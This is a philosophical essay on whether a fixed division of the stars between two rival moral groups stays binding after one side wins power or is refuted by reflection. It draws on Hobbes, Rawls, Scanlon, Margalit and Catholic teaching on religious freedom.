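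The claim that winning gives no new reason to think the loser mistaken is slightly too strong, because a victory can be weak evidence. But in the invented example used earlier, confidence rises only from 50% to 55%. That is far from a refutation, which would raise different questions. The groups could also have worked out when they signed that whoever won would be slightly more likely to be right, and they still chose fixed shares.

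A winner might reply that it needs no new evidence because it always thought the loser's projects worthless. The welfare group, for example, considers an untouched star wasted. Thomas Hobbes answers this well in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where he says that whatever could not stop a man from making a promise should not count as an obstacle to keeping it. The welfare group already held its opinion of untouched stars when it signed. If that opinion were enough to release it, the agreement would never have bound it, or the preservation group, which thinks no better of the welfare group's plans.

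The welfare group could argue more forcefully that every star left empty means billions of happy lives are never lived, and that no promise can matter more than that. It would then be claiming that something outweighs its obligation, not that the obligation has ended. This claim may or may not be right, but it has little to do with winning. The same lives were at stake when the group signed, and it was willing to give them up in exchange for protection against losing everything, so winning has only given it a chance to take them back.

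The last premise, that an event people planned for doesn't cancel their plan, is easy to accept in ordinary insurance. An insurer can't use a lightning strike as grounds for canceling a lightning policy. A homeowner whose house was never struck can't demand the premiums back, because the policy covered the house all along. Similarly, the welfare group was protected for as long as it might have lost.

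Hobbes says that people are freed from a covenant only by performing it or by being forgiven by the other party, so winning does not free them. Even if performance is impossible, he thinks a person still owes the value of what they promised or, failing that, a sincere effort. Victory makes performance easier, if anything, since the welfare group can now leave half the stars alone without endangering itself. The preservation group could forgive the debt, but a helpless group may have no choice about forgiving one that controls every ship.

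Hobbes allows one exception, which would protect the losing group if it protects anyone here. Where no common power can enforce a covenant and neither side has yet performed, any reasonable suspicion that the other will not perform makes it void. The cause of the fear must have arisen after the promise, and a victory meets that condition. But Hobbes makes the exception because whoever performs first might be betraying himself to an enemy, and a group that controls every ship has no such fear.

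The premise needs one qualification, because parties can cover an event by agreeing that their agreement will end when it happens. Some insurance policies, for example, pay out once and then expire. More accurately, an event the parties planned for changes their duties only in the way they agreed. Under a fixed division, they agreed that a victory would not change their duties.

### Shares that came from strength

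A winner might object that the old shares had no moral basis. The preservation group could have held out for half the stars at even odds, but might have had to settle for a fifth at 70 to 30. The value of happy lives and untouched planets is the same in both cases, so the shares reflect the odds of victory rather than the merits of either view. The winner may conclude that if strength determined the shares then, it can do so again now.

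But the shares were already based on the odds of this victory. A homeowner on a hilltop pays more for lightning insurance than one in a valley because the risk is higher, but after a strike the insurer can't recalculate the premium as though the risk had been 100% all along. The winner is asking to recalculate the shares in the same way. And if the trouble with the old shares is that they didn't reflect merit, giving everything to whoever has the most ships doesn't reflect merit either.

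The objection is stronger when the losing side makes it. Forethought compares early deals to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if such people maximize expected utility, they will all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. But the parties to an early deal are only partly ignorant of their future positions. The better they can guess who will win, the more the terms depend on bargaining power and the less on what would be good for everyone.

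At 99 to 1 in Forethought's model, the stronger side insists on at least 91% of the resources, and the weaker side would accept about 0.01%. A group that had agreed to 0.01% could reasonably complain that the terms were unfair. But that complaint would be about the original agreement, and it would have the same merit if neither side had won yet.

A winner that used to be the weaker side has the best case for release, because it may have agreed under duress. Suppose the preservation group had a 30% chance of winning, signed for a tenth of the stars, and then unexpectedly gained control of every ship. It now says it agreed to such a small share only because it would probably have lost everything otherwise.

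Hobbes would hold it to the deal. He thinks promises made from fear are binding where there is no government to rule otherwise. Prisoners of war must pay the ransom they promised, because they got their lives in return. A weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Rousseau thought his brigand had no claim to the purse, and most people today would probably agree. As Forethought notes, courts can release people from contracts for duress, mistake or unconscionability (roughly, outrageously one-sided terms).

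Still, a weak party isn't necessarily under duress. If nobody owned the stars and the welfare group was likely to reach them first, its offer of a tenth made the preservation group better off, and it didn't threaten to do anything it had no right to do. If it had threatened to bombard the preservation group's home planets, the promise would be much more like one made under duress.

Mutual gain doesn't distinguish these cases. Ord measures the gains from a moral trade against a default, which is what would happen without the trade. A brigand's victim also gains by that measure, since the default is getting shot. Whether the preservation group agreed freely depends on who made its default so bad and whether they had any right to.

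If the preservation group did sign under duress, the threat kept its promise from ever being binding. The group would have been equally free of the obligation if it had lost, and winning only made it safe to say so. A group that made the threats and then won cannot use duress as an excuse.

Enemies have usually threatened each other by the time they make peace. If promises made under threat were never binding, hardly any war could end by agreement. That seems to me a good reason to agree with Hobbes that most peace treaties are binding, even if he is wrong about promises made to robbers.

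### Agreements that last only as long as a balance of power

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) uses the term *modus vivendi* for an agreement like a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would not benefit it, but each is ready to harm the other in pursuit of its goals if conditions change. His example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other once it became dominant.

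Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. One person might support basic liberties because her religion teaches toleration, another because he follows Kant or Mill, and a third because she thinks political values like these normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. The test is whether each would still support the principles if their own outlook became dominant.

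The division of the stars looks much more like a modus vivendi. Both groups have moral reasons for signing, but so did many sixteenth-century believers, and each group would still rather have everything. Rawls also doubts that classical utilitarians can reliably pass his test, since restricting some people's liberties might maximize total welfare, though he hopes a revised utilitarianism could pass. The welfare group has a similar problem, because filling the other half of the stars might do the most good.

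French history shows how such agreements can end. Henri IV granted toleration to French Protestants, the Huguenots, in the 1598 Edict of Nantes. According to Dees, in *Establishing Toleration*, the edict never really worked. Huguenots remained suspicious of Catholics, Catholics would not accept Huguenots as loyal subjects, and both sides put what trust they had in Henri's government rather than in each other. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685.

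The objection may well be right as a prediction about what a winner will do. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that Rawls is too quick to treat a self-interested democratic agreement like a treaty, because citizens who expect to gain from democracy over the long run can have reason to uphold it whether or not their side is in power. But her argument relies on institutions in which people share power and pass it back and forth, so it offers much less hope if one group has won permanently.

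How long people will keep an agreement is a separate matter from how long they ought to. Rawls is explaining what makes an agreement stable, not claiming that the stronger side stops owing anything once it can get away with breaking its word. A man who repays loans only when the lender can sue him is an unreliable borrower, but if the lender loses the paperwork, he still owes the money. Likewise, Louis was able to revoke the edict, but that doesn't show that he owed the Huguenots nothing.

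Spinoza, in *Political Treatise*, does claim that the obligation ends. An alliance holds only while fear of loss or hope of profit moves both states. When either loses its fear or hope, it may leave, and its former ally can't accuse it of treachery. Both states joined on the same terms, that whichever was first free of fear would use its freedom as it thought best. The abandoned ally can blame only its own foolishness. Spinoza adds that nobody makes a contract about the future without assuming certain circumstances will hold, and that if they change, the whole situation changes.

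Much of this depends on Spinoza's view that a state has exactly as much right as it has power, which is open to Rousseau's complaint that the word "right" then adds nothing. But Spinoza's point about the shared condition holds even without that view. If both groups understood that their deal would end as soon as one of them was safe, they agreed to a truce, which people are free to make, and ending it at that point breaks no promise.

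A truce is worth much less than a permanent division, however. In the square-root model, if the shares lapse when one group wins, each group is back to an even chance of everything or nothing, and its long-run expected utility is 0.5. It gets 0.707 only if the winner leaves the loser's half alone. So if the two groups signed to insure themselves, they can't have meant their agreement to end when one of them won.

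Forethought makes a related point about agreements that expire on a fixed date. If one side is stronger by then, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the parties lose much of what an early deal could have given them. They may also race for a better bargaining position as the date approaches. Forethought still sees some use for temporary agreements when people don't know what they are dividing. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. A fixed date may also arrive while the parties are still evenly matched, whereas an agreement that ends when one side wins expires when the loser has the least power to bargain.

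Spinoza is right that people make contracts based on assumptions, and a big enough surprise might undermine almost any agreement. But the two groups can't have assumed that the balance of power would last, because they agreed to the division out of fear that it wouldn't. If the welfare group wanted only a truce, it should have said so when the preservation group could still build its own ships.

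## The realist case for ending a refuted view's share

Suppose now that neither group has overpowered the other, but long and careful reflection has shown that the welfare group was right about the stars. Half of the stars still stay empty because of the division. Everybody has now learned that the other group's projects were a waste, which they would not have learned from that group losing its fleet. A moral realist may well wonder why anyone should go on setting stars aside for those projects.

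In a simple model, there are 100 units of resources and exactly one of the two views is correct. Reflection will eventually show which one, and both groups want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. The value of the future is the number of units used as the correct view recommends. A fixed equal division permanently reserves 50 units for happy lives and 50 for untouched planets. A conditional division puts all 100 toward the view that reflection vindicates.

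| Agreement | Well-used units if the welfare view is correct | Well-used units if the preservation view is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for happy lives | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed equal division | 50 | 50 |
| Everything for preservation | 0 | 100 |
| Conditional division | 100 | 100 |

No fixed division can match the bottom row. If the welfare view has a probability *p* of being correct and the groups reserve a share *s* for its projects, the expected number of well-used units is 100 × [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]. When *p* is 70%, an equal division gives 50, and the best fixed division, which reserves everything for happy lives, gives 70. The conditional division gives 100 for every value of *p*.

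The groups don't have to agree about the probability. If the welfare group is 90% confident in its own view and the preservation group is 80% confident in its own, both still prefer the conditional division to equal halves. Each also prefers it to having every star permanently follow its own current view, which would be worth 90 to the welfare group and 80 to the preservation group.

Risk aversion doesn't support the fixed division either. Suppose both groups value well-used units by their square root. An equal division is then worth about 0.707, as it was when the danger was a rival fleet, but the alternative is now worth 1 for certain rather than a gamble worth 0.5. Insurance moves resources to the situation where the insured person needs them most, and a group that wants what is right will never need resources for a view that reflection has refuted.

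Neither group has to compensate the other for accepting these terms. Ava had to offer Ben six units because he didn't share her interest in whether totalism was correct, but the two groups want the same thing whatever the verdict. A reader of Forethought's short version extends this reasoning and drops the shares altogether. The reader suggests that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligent AI that aims at "the good", while admitting that the idea is politically remote.

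The model's fixed division reserves stars for a view's projects, not for the people who hold the view. If the preservation group owned its half, it would accept the verdict and fill its stars with happy lives, so a fixed division of ownership would also yield 100. The waste comes from reserving stars for a view that none of its former holders still wants to act on.

### What the case assumes

The argument that there should be no share for a refuted view has four premises:

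1. Exactly one of the rival views is correct about how to use the resources.
2. Reflection reliably identifies it.
3. Both parties want what is right, whatever it is.
4. The refuted view's projects have no value.

If nothing makes either view correct, as many anti-realists think, none of the table's columns applies, and a conditional division depends on an event that can't happen. But a realist can doubt the first premise too, because both groups might be partly right. Suppose the best future fills 70 units with happy lives and leaves 30 untouched. If the groups had agreed to give everything to whichever view was closer to the truth, the welfare view would get all 100 units and use 70 of them well. A fixed equal division would use 80 well (all 50 of the filled units and 30 of the untouched ones). Or some third view might be correct, in which case both agreements might achieve nothing. The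 groups can avoid both problems by tying the shares to whatever use reflection supports, rather than to which group wins the argument.

Reflection may also fail to reach a verdict. Forethought would have Ava and Ben's deal lapse if their arbiter couldn't decide. The two groups would probably want a fallback, such as equal halves. Even if the chance of a verdict is only 40%, a conditional division with that fallback gives an expected 70 units, still more than 50. A mistaken verdict is worse than no verdict, because the wrong view then gets everything.

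People may be unable to understand even a correct verdict. Forethought compares the difficulty to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might accept the conclusion if he already wanted to defer to wiser people. Otherwise, he would have no reason to give up anything for it.

### Parties who want a particular end

Realism doesn't guarantee that people will care about moral truth. Forethought expects that if realism is true, the correct view will strike most people as weird or even alien. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that believing an act is wrong necessarily makes a person at least somewhat averse to it. If so, people who dislike where an argument is going have a reason not to hear the rest. Externalists think that a person could believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case people could agree with the argument and carry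 on as before. Forethought sees hints of both reactions in how people respond to charity. Some avoid being told how much they ought to give, while others agree that they ought to give and still don't.

Suppose both groups consist of people like Daniel, who wants the stars left alone whether or not that is right. Each group values its share of the stars at the square root of that share, and each has an even chance of being refuted. A conditional division is then worth 0.5 to each group, and fixed halves are worth 0.707. The figures are the same for a war between the fleets, because Daniel would lose the stars whether his side was defeated or his view was refuted. He therefore has the same reason to insure against refutation as against defeat.

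Forethought gives an example of such insurance. Ava's mathematical research depends on an unproven conjecture being true, and Ben's depends on its being false. They agree that whoever's work is vindicated will pay the other. The person who was wrong therefore gets the money, whereas a conditional division gives the stars to the person who was right. Ava and Ben's agreement makes sense if each of them wants, among other things, to make a living.

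The groups may also have different motives. Suppose everyone in the preservation group is like Daniel, and everyone in the welfare group is like Ruth and would change sides if the argument went against them. Both groups think the two views are equally likely to be correct, and each has an even chance of seizing everything. If the welfare group wins, it will follow the verdict and use all 100 units well. If the preservation group wins, it will leave every star alone whatever the verdict, which has an even chance of being right. So the welfare group expects an average of 75 well-used units from fighting.

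Now suppose the welfare group offers the Daniels a guaranteed share, to use as they like. Giving them a quarter of the stars would raise the welfare group's expectation to 87.5 units, and the group gains from offering any share below half. By the square-root measure, the Daniels gain from any share above a quarter. Both sides should therefore want a deal between a quarter and a half, and under that deal the preservation view keeps its stars even if reflection refutes it. Although the welfare group cares only about doing what is right, it has a good reason to promise a share to a view that may be wrong, because its rival would otherwise have an even chance of taking everything and ignoring what reflection concludes.

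A party like Daniel might still sign a conditional division if he were confident enough of being vindicated. With square-root values, he prefers it to a guaranteed half once his confidence exceeds about 71%. Two rival groups could both be that confident, though at least one of them would be wrong.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He imagines unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI who fear spoiling the future of Islam. They look for advice that they would also want an atheist on the other side to follow, and he thinks they could settle on the same kind of reflection he favors. They would expect it to end with everyone "seeing the light of Islam". He expects a different outcome, but says he would rather they kept imagining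 their triumph than felt tempted to interfere.

An agreement to follow the outcome of moral reflection is poor evidence that the parties want what is right, because some of them may have signed expecting the verdict to benefit them. Those parties will be the quickest to look for a fault in a verdict against them.

### How much a refuted share costs

The fourth premise, that a refuted view's projects are worthless, is often too strong. Suppose each unit the refuted view controls does a fraction *k* of the good it would do under the correct view. A fixed equal division of 100 units is then worth 50 + 50*k*. If *k* is 0.9, the division is worth 95, and ending the refuted view's share would gain only five.

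Giving a refuted view a share could sacrifice little if the rival projects overlap. In Forethought's example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If reflection then showed that only bliss mattered, little bliss would have been lost by also pursuing wisdom. Overlap is harder when two groups want the same thing done in incompatible ways. In another Forethought example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they disagree about which god to worship, and no act of worship would satisfy both.

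The fraction *k* can also be negative. If Tomasik's welfarists are right about wild animals, an ecosystem preserved with all its suffering may be worse than an empty planet. At *k* = −1, the harm in one half of the stars cancels the good in the other, so the fixed division has no net value.

The model also assumes that every unit matters equally to the correct view, but some views are much easier to satisfy. In Forethought's division of the galaxies, the majority with ordinary moral views gets the Milky Way and the total utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Suppose the ordinary view gets 99% of all the value it could want from one galaxy. If reflection vindicates that view, taking back the other galaxies would gain at most the remaining 1%. If reflection vindicates the utilitarians instead, ending the majority's share would gain them only one galaxy out of billions. By either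 view's standard, a conditional division would bring the future only slightly closer to the best possible one.

People could dispute whether one galaxy is a small loss, though. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) discusses an earlier form of the example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines an AI that discovers what is objectively right and does it. If producing as much pleasure as possible is right, the AI might convert the whole accessible universe into matter that only produces pleasure, and kill everyone in the process. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and other animals, which would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. He admits that anyone with this preference doesn't always put morality first, but thinks the preference is compatible with giving morality great weight.

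Haggstrom doubts that it is. The choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the other galaxies can't excuse it. By his illustrative figures, Bostrom might be choosing a galaxy with 10²⁴ thriving beings over one with 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares the appeal to fractions to defending a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive. (Haggstrom says that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve. His complaint is about what it implies.)

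This is a good objection if the utilitarians are right, because on their view the last galaxy matters as much as the first, but it is much weaker if the ordinary view is right, because on that view even a second galaxy adds little. So how much is lost by honoring a refuted share depends a great deal on which view reflection refutes. Bostrom's preserve also looks like Daniel's insurance, for someone who wants to do what is right but doesn't want to lose everything else he cares about if doing right turns out to be terrible for him.

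If the welfare group and the preservation group both count every star equally, they are far from this happy arrangement, and leaving half the stars to a refuted view loses 50 units. If the preservation group mainly wants a few systems with strange planets and dim stars, it could keep them and the welfare view would lose little.

### What they should have signed and what they did sign

Suppose all four premises hold, but the groups signed a fixed division anyway, perhaps because nobody thought of a conditional one. Reflection has vindicated the welfare group, which now argues that both groups would have chosen a conditional division if they had thought clearly, and that it may therefore act as though they had.

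Rawls makes a similar argument when he defends principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them behind a veil of ignorance. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, but nobody made an offer, no court may make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

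Dworkin does allow that an imaginary agreement can draw attention to a real reason. Suppose two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. If the first says, "You would have agreed to this before we started," he is pointing out that the proposal is fair and sensible. If the second can show that it isn't, he doesn't also have to answer for an agreement he never made. Similarly, the welfare group can point out that half the stars are going to waste. That waste may be a strong reason to reopen the division, but the fact that the groups would once have agreed to a different contract doesn't make it any stronger.

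The welfare group is in a worse position than the man who wants the painting, because Dworkin had signed nothing, while the group signed an agreement that requires the opposite of what it now proposes. Dworkin thinks that when people misjudge their own interests in a real contract, having signed it is still a strong reason to hold them to it. He is writing about self-interest, but a group that misjudged how best to serve morality has also signed a real contract.

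Courts sometimes ask what the parties would have agreed to when a contract is ambiguous or doesn't cover what happened, according to Charny's *Hypothetical Bargains* (1991). If the groups wrote only "half each", a judge could reasonably ask whether they meant those words to survive a refutation. "Half each, even if reflection shows one of us to be mistaken" leaves much less room for that question. A phrase like "whatever happens" falls in between. Charny opens with a builder who promised to cover a property owner "against all loss" connected with the work. Even that wording left room for a dispute about whether the promise included the owner's liabilities to other people.

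Filling a gap this way also requires deciding whose agreement to imagine. Charny distinguishes what these particular parties would have negotiated from what they would have chosen if rational and perfectly informed. Real Daniels would have insisted on insurance. Perfectly informed parties would already have known which view was correct and had no uncertainty to bargain over, so a judge who imagined their agreement would be enforcing the verdict on the views rather than a bargain.

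One reader of Forethought's short version has more faith in unsigned deals than Dworkin does. The reader suggests that some kinds of agents could reason later and then have an insurer pay everyone whose house burned down, with a small charge to everyone else, though nobody had bought a policy. But this reader still wants people who sign power-sharing deals now to state that such later reasoning will take precedence if it works out. That is sensible advice, because not everyone can be relied on to assume that term if the deal leaves it out.

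The welfare group might instead ask to void the division as a mistake. This request would be more than regret at losing a bet, because two groups that both wanted what was right could have seen at the outset that it was a bad idea to reserve stars permanently for a view even if it was later refuted. But voiding the division would leave them with no agreement, rather than the one they should have made, and the stars would go to whoever could take them.

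If the preservation group's members are like Ruth, the welfare group doesn't need any of these arguments. It can ask for the stars, and the preservation group, which no longer wants them empty, will release it from the agreement. If its members are like Daniel, the preservation group will probably refuse. But people like Daniel who thought their chances were even had no reason to prefer a conditional division, so the welfare group can't claim that they should have signed one.

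## Realist reasons to honor the share anyway

A member of the welfare group who wants to do what is right, whatever it is, now knows that distant stars should hold happy lives. She also knows that her group promised half of those stars to people who will keep them empty. If there are moral truths, one of them may be that people should keep their promises. In that case, wanting to do what is right gives her a reason to stay out of the half her group promised away.

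The strength of that reason depends on what reflection has vindicated. It may have shown only that a future full of happy lives is better than an empty one. Someone can accept that and still think it wrong to improve the future by theft or fraud, as many moral views imply. Or it may have vindicated act utilitarianism, on which the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing. A promise then matters only through its effects, such as the trust people lose when someone breaks it, and these effects would have to be enormous to justify leaving half the stars empty. So a realist who wants to honor the share usually has to think that morality involves more than promoting wellbeing.

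### What a promise gives the other side

Theories of promising differ mainly about where the obligation comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four common answers: people's power to bind themselves just by promising, a social convention, the expectations a promise creates, and a joint commitment between the two sides.

T. M. Scanlon's theory, in chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), relies on expectations. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he argues that one such principle covers promises. Put in terms of the two groups, it has six conditions:

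1. The welfare group intentionally leads the preservation group to expect that it will stay out of half the stars.
2. It knows that the preservation group wants to be assured of this.
3. It acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe it has succeeded.
4. The preservation group knows that the welfare group has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The welfare group intends the preservation group to know this, and knows that it does.
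6. The preservation group knows that too.

The welfare group must then stay out, unless the preservation group consents to let it in or there is some special justification for entering.

Scanlon also defends a weaker principle, under which people who have led others to rely on them must take reasonable steps to prevent those others from suffering a loss. A timely warning or compensation may be enough. Under that principle alone, the welfare group could give a thousand years' warning that it was coming and offer the preservation group some attractive moons as compensation. The principle for promises demands more, because people who ask for a promise want the promised thing to happen.

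None of the six conditions requires the preservation group's project to be any good. But Scanlon's argument for the principle depends on assurance being worth having, and a realist could dispute this. If Daniel never had a good reason to want the stars empty, an assurance that they will stay empty seems worth very little, even though he wants it.

But if promises stopped binding whenever reflection showed the other side's project to be worthless, this promise would have given people like Daniel no protection if they lost the argument. The preservation group asked for it largely because the welfare group already thought untouched stars were a waste. Scanlon's test depends on what people in such a position generally have reason to want, and people generally have reason to want room to act on their own judgment, even though some of their judgments will be wrong.

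This reply is weaker against a narrower exception that applies only when a refutation really is reliable, and so would leave most promises untouched. People like Ruth would welcome that exception. Daniel would still object, and he has a better reason than his taste for empty stars. He gave up his chance of taking everything in return for half, and the deal protected the welfare group from him for centuries. If the welfare group now takes his half, it keeps the benefit of that protection while taking back what it gave him in exchange.

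The same is true of much smaller exchanges. Liberman (2020) recounts Scanlon's case of two strangers on opposite sides of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon on his side. They come from different societies and share no convention of promising, but they promise to exchange the weapons. Suppose the first hunter gets his weapon back and then learns that the second wants his own to hunt a monster that doesn't exist. The first should still throw it across, because the second has kept his promise.

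Liberman's objection to Scanlon's theory is that people don't always expect the promises they receive to be kept. If the preservation group always suspected that the welfare group would take the stars once it won the argument, the third condition might fail, and the welfare group would owe less because people trusted it less. That seems wrong, which is a reason to prefer a theory on which people bind themselves directly, whatever anyone expects. Ronquist's *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* describes the ordinary understanding of promises, on which people owe it to whoever received their promise to keep it. Only the receiver can release them, as Hobbes also thought. Daniel hasn't released the welfare group from its promise, and a verdict about the stars doesn't release it either.

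### Worthless projects and cruel ones

If the second hunter wanted his weapon so that he could murder his brother, the first hunter should not hand it over. Most people think that a promise to do something seriously wrong isn't binding, but that a promise to support something pointless often is. A man who promised his aunt that he would look after her collection of bottle tops should probably do so, but he should break a promise to her to go on poisoning the neighbor's cats.

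Empty stars look much more like bottle tops than like poisoned cats, because the lives that could have filled them never begin, so nobody suffers. Some realists would say people have a duty to create happy lives whenever they can. If so, leaving a star empty is wrong as well as wasteful, and the welfare group has promised to stand by while a wrong continues. But few people think a couple who decide against having a child have wronged the child.

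Harmful projects differ from wasteful ones in more than the amount of value lost, because they usually have victims, who never agreed to the division. The two groups can bargain over their own claims, but neither can waive someone else's claim not to be tortured. In the earlier model of 100 units, honoring an equal division loses 50 units of value if the refuted view's projects are worthless, and 55 if each unit does a tenth as much harm as it could have done good. If only the total mattered, a promise strong enough to justify losing 50 units would probably justify losing 55.

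Suppose the welfare group had signed with a different rival, an ordeal group that believes suffering ennobles people and plans to settle its stars with people in constant pain. Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, would call this a rotten compromise, an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order in which systematic cruelty and humiliation are permanent. He notes that the people who suffer are usually not parties to the agreement. His main test case is the US Constitution, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over slaves who had escaped from other states. He judges it partly by whether its framers could have expected, in good faith, that the union would help end slavery within about a generation.

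Margalit allows people to accept a rotten compromise only if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. If the ordeal group has an even chance of seizing all 100 units, the expected cruelty without a deal is 50 units' worth. An equal division guarantees the same 50, so it doesn't reduce the expected cruelty. A deal that gave the ordeal group a quarter of the stars would cut the amount to 25 and might qualify, though people could argue about whether twice as much cruelty is "much worse".

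Margalit points out that a treaty based on genocide, torture or slavery is void under international law, but he thinks that signing a rotten compromise can still limit what a state may do later. In one of his thought experiments, a state called Over-Dog has conquered two provinces of its neighbor, Under-Dog. Bread is full of oppressed people, while Butter is nearly empty but contains a revered battlefield and perhaps some natural gas. Over-Dog will return one province if Under-Dog gives up the other for good. If Under-Dog takes Butter and abandons the people of Bread, the compromise is rotten. But Margalit thinks the next generation of Under-Dogs would not be entitled to revoke it and go to war over Bread, because their country lost its special standing in the matter when it signed. Outsiders might still be justified in intervening to protect human rights.

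This seems too hard on the people of Bread. Under-Dog's past behavior may be a reason to doubt it would be a good rescuer, but it is hard to see why victims should lose a possible rescuer because of an agreement they never made. Even if the welfare group has signed with the ordeal group, it should still be free to protect the people living in pain.

Margalit judges the opposite choice differently. If Under-Dog takes Bread and gives up Butter, the deal is merely shabby, though still unjust because Butter rightfully belongs to Under-Dog. Margalit thinks a promise made for the sake of lasting peace binds more strongly than an ordinary promise, and binds later generations too, because nobody wants to live in a world where a peace agreement is only a ceasefire. He therefore disagrees with anyone who would argue that breaking a promise to a bully is a smaller evil than giving up one's own land.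 The division with the preservation group is at worst shabby, because the welfare group gave up stars that should have held happy lives and got security in return.

Wild animals are a harder case. If Tomasik's deep ecologists filled their stars with ecosystems, a great many animals would suffer, but nobody would intend it. Margalit defines cruelty as willful, and he singles out cruelty and humiliation because they undermine the idea of a shared humanity, which doesn't obviously include animals. His limit isn't sharp even in human cases. A Commonweal review of his later book points out that he finds compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than compromise with Hitler's, though both were cruel. Still, a realist who learned that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering would have good reason to extend the limit to cover it, since the animals didn't agree to the division either.

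A group that crosses the limit doesn't have to lose its stars. The ordeal group could keep its half and use it for something else that hurt nobody. The promise would no longer protect cruel uses, but the welfare group would still have to respect the boundary.

### The claim that error has no rights

This remedy assumes that the stars belong to people, who may use them only in certain ways. A realist could think instead that half the stars belonged to the preservation *view* only while it might have been correct, so its claim ended when reflection refuted it. In the twentieth century, Catholic theologians had a similar dispute about religion.

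At the Second Vatican Council (1962–65), Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani opposed a declaration on religious freedom. According to First Things' *The Last Laugh of Alfredo Ottaviani*, his theological argument rested on the proposition that "error has no rights". The minority that sided with him accepted that pluralist societies had to tolerate other religions, but Conley explains that they saw this tolerance as a lesser evil that kept the civil peace, not as those religions' right.

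The American Jesuit John Courtney Murray sets out this position in *The Problem of Religious Freedom* (1965). On this view, a sincere person whose religion is false has a right not to be forced to give it up, but no right to spread it. Some theologians also denied such people a right to worship in public. The state should suppress false religions where Catholics are a large majority and it can do so without disturbing the peace. Elsewhere it may tolerate them. If the same principle applied to the stars, the preservation group's half would be a concession that the welfare group could withdraw as soon as it was strong enough.

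Murray claims only to be reporting both sides, though he leaves little doubt about which he prefers. Supporters of the newer view think that governments are not competent to judge which religion is true, and that the slogan about error confuses two kinds of right. Defenders of the older view ask whether a man who mistakenly thinks you owe him five dollars has a right to the money. He doesn't, but Murray replies that a right to demand something is different from an immunity, which is a right to be left alone. Religious freedom is an immunity. The US Constitution protects both Jehovah's Witnesses and Catholics from government suppression without endorsing the beliefs of either.

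Murray also draws on a 1953 address by Pope Pius XII. The Pope accepted that whatever is contrary to truth has no right to exist or spread, but he denied that the state must therefore suppress it wherever it can. Likewise, even if a refuted view has no claim to anything, it doesn't follow that the welfare group may take the stars from people who still hold that view.

The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) professes that there is one true religion, found in the Catholic Church, and that everyone has a duty to seek the truth and hold on to it. But it bases religious freedom on the dignity of persons, who can carry out this duty properly only if nobody coerces them. Because the right comes from human nature and not from anyone's state of mind, people keep it even if they neglect to look for the truth. So the bishops were realists who were sure that other religions were at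 least partly mistaken, and they still thought that the followers of those religions had a right to religious freedom.

They let a government limit these rights to protect other people's rights, public peace and public morality, so it could certainly stop the ordeal group. Catholics still disagree about how much the declaration changed. Catholic Culture's *Dignitatis humanae and Traditional Teaching on Church and State* argues that it is consistent with the older teaching and leaves the authorities considerable power to restrict religious activity. VoegelinView's *Freedom, Truth, and Human Dignity* discusses a scholar, Rico, who thinks Pope John Paul II tied freedom so closely to truth that he put at risk a right people are supposed to keep when they are wrong.

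Only part of the Catholic argument applies to the stars. Murray's point about competence doesn't help Daniel if everyone can see that reflection has refuted his view. Freedom from coercion also doesn't entitle anyone to half of everything. The Council says religious communities have a right to acquire and use suitable funds and property, but human dignity can't explain why Daniel's group should have fifty units rather than five.

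The agreement can explain that. The man in the five-dollar example gets nothing because nobody owes him anything. If you had borrowed five dollars from him, you would have to repay him even if he meant to put the money in the collection plate of a false religion. He has a right to the money because he lent it to you, and he is free to choose the religion because he is a person. Daniel similarly has a claim to the stars because the welfare group promised them to him, and his mistake about what to do with them doesn't cancel the debt.

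### A right to waste the stars

Jeremy Waldron defended a more general version of this idea in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). One of his examples is a man who wins money fairly in a lottery, spends it all on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. Waldron thinks the man may be acting wrongly, but that others still have no right to stop him. These claims are consistent because the first is about what the man should do and the second is about what others may do to him.

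Waldron's weak claim is that there can be a right to do wrong, and his strong claim is that there must be, given the nature of rights (the terms are from a Pomona College overview). His argument for the strong claim is roughly that rights protect important choices about how to live, and if they covered only acts that morality neither requires nor forbids, they would protect little more than trivial choices such as what to eat for breakfast. Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, disputes the division Waldron relies on between required, prohibited and indifferent acts, but Daniel needs only the weak claim.

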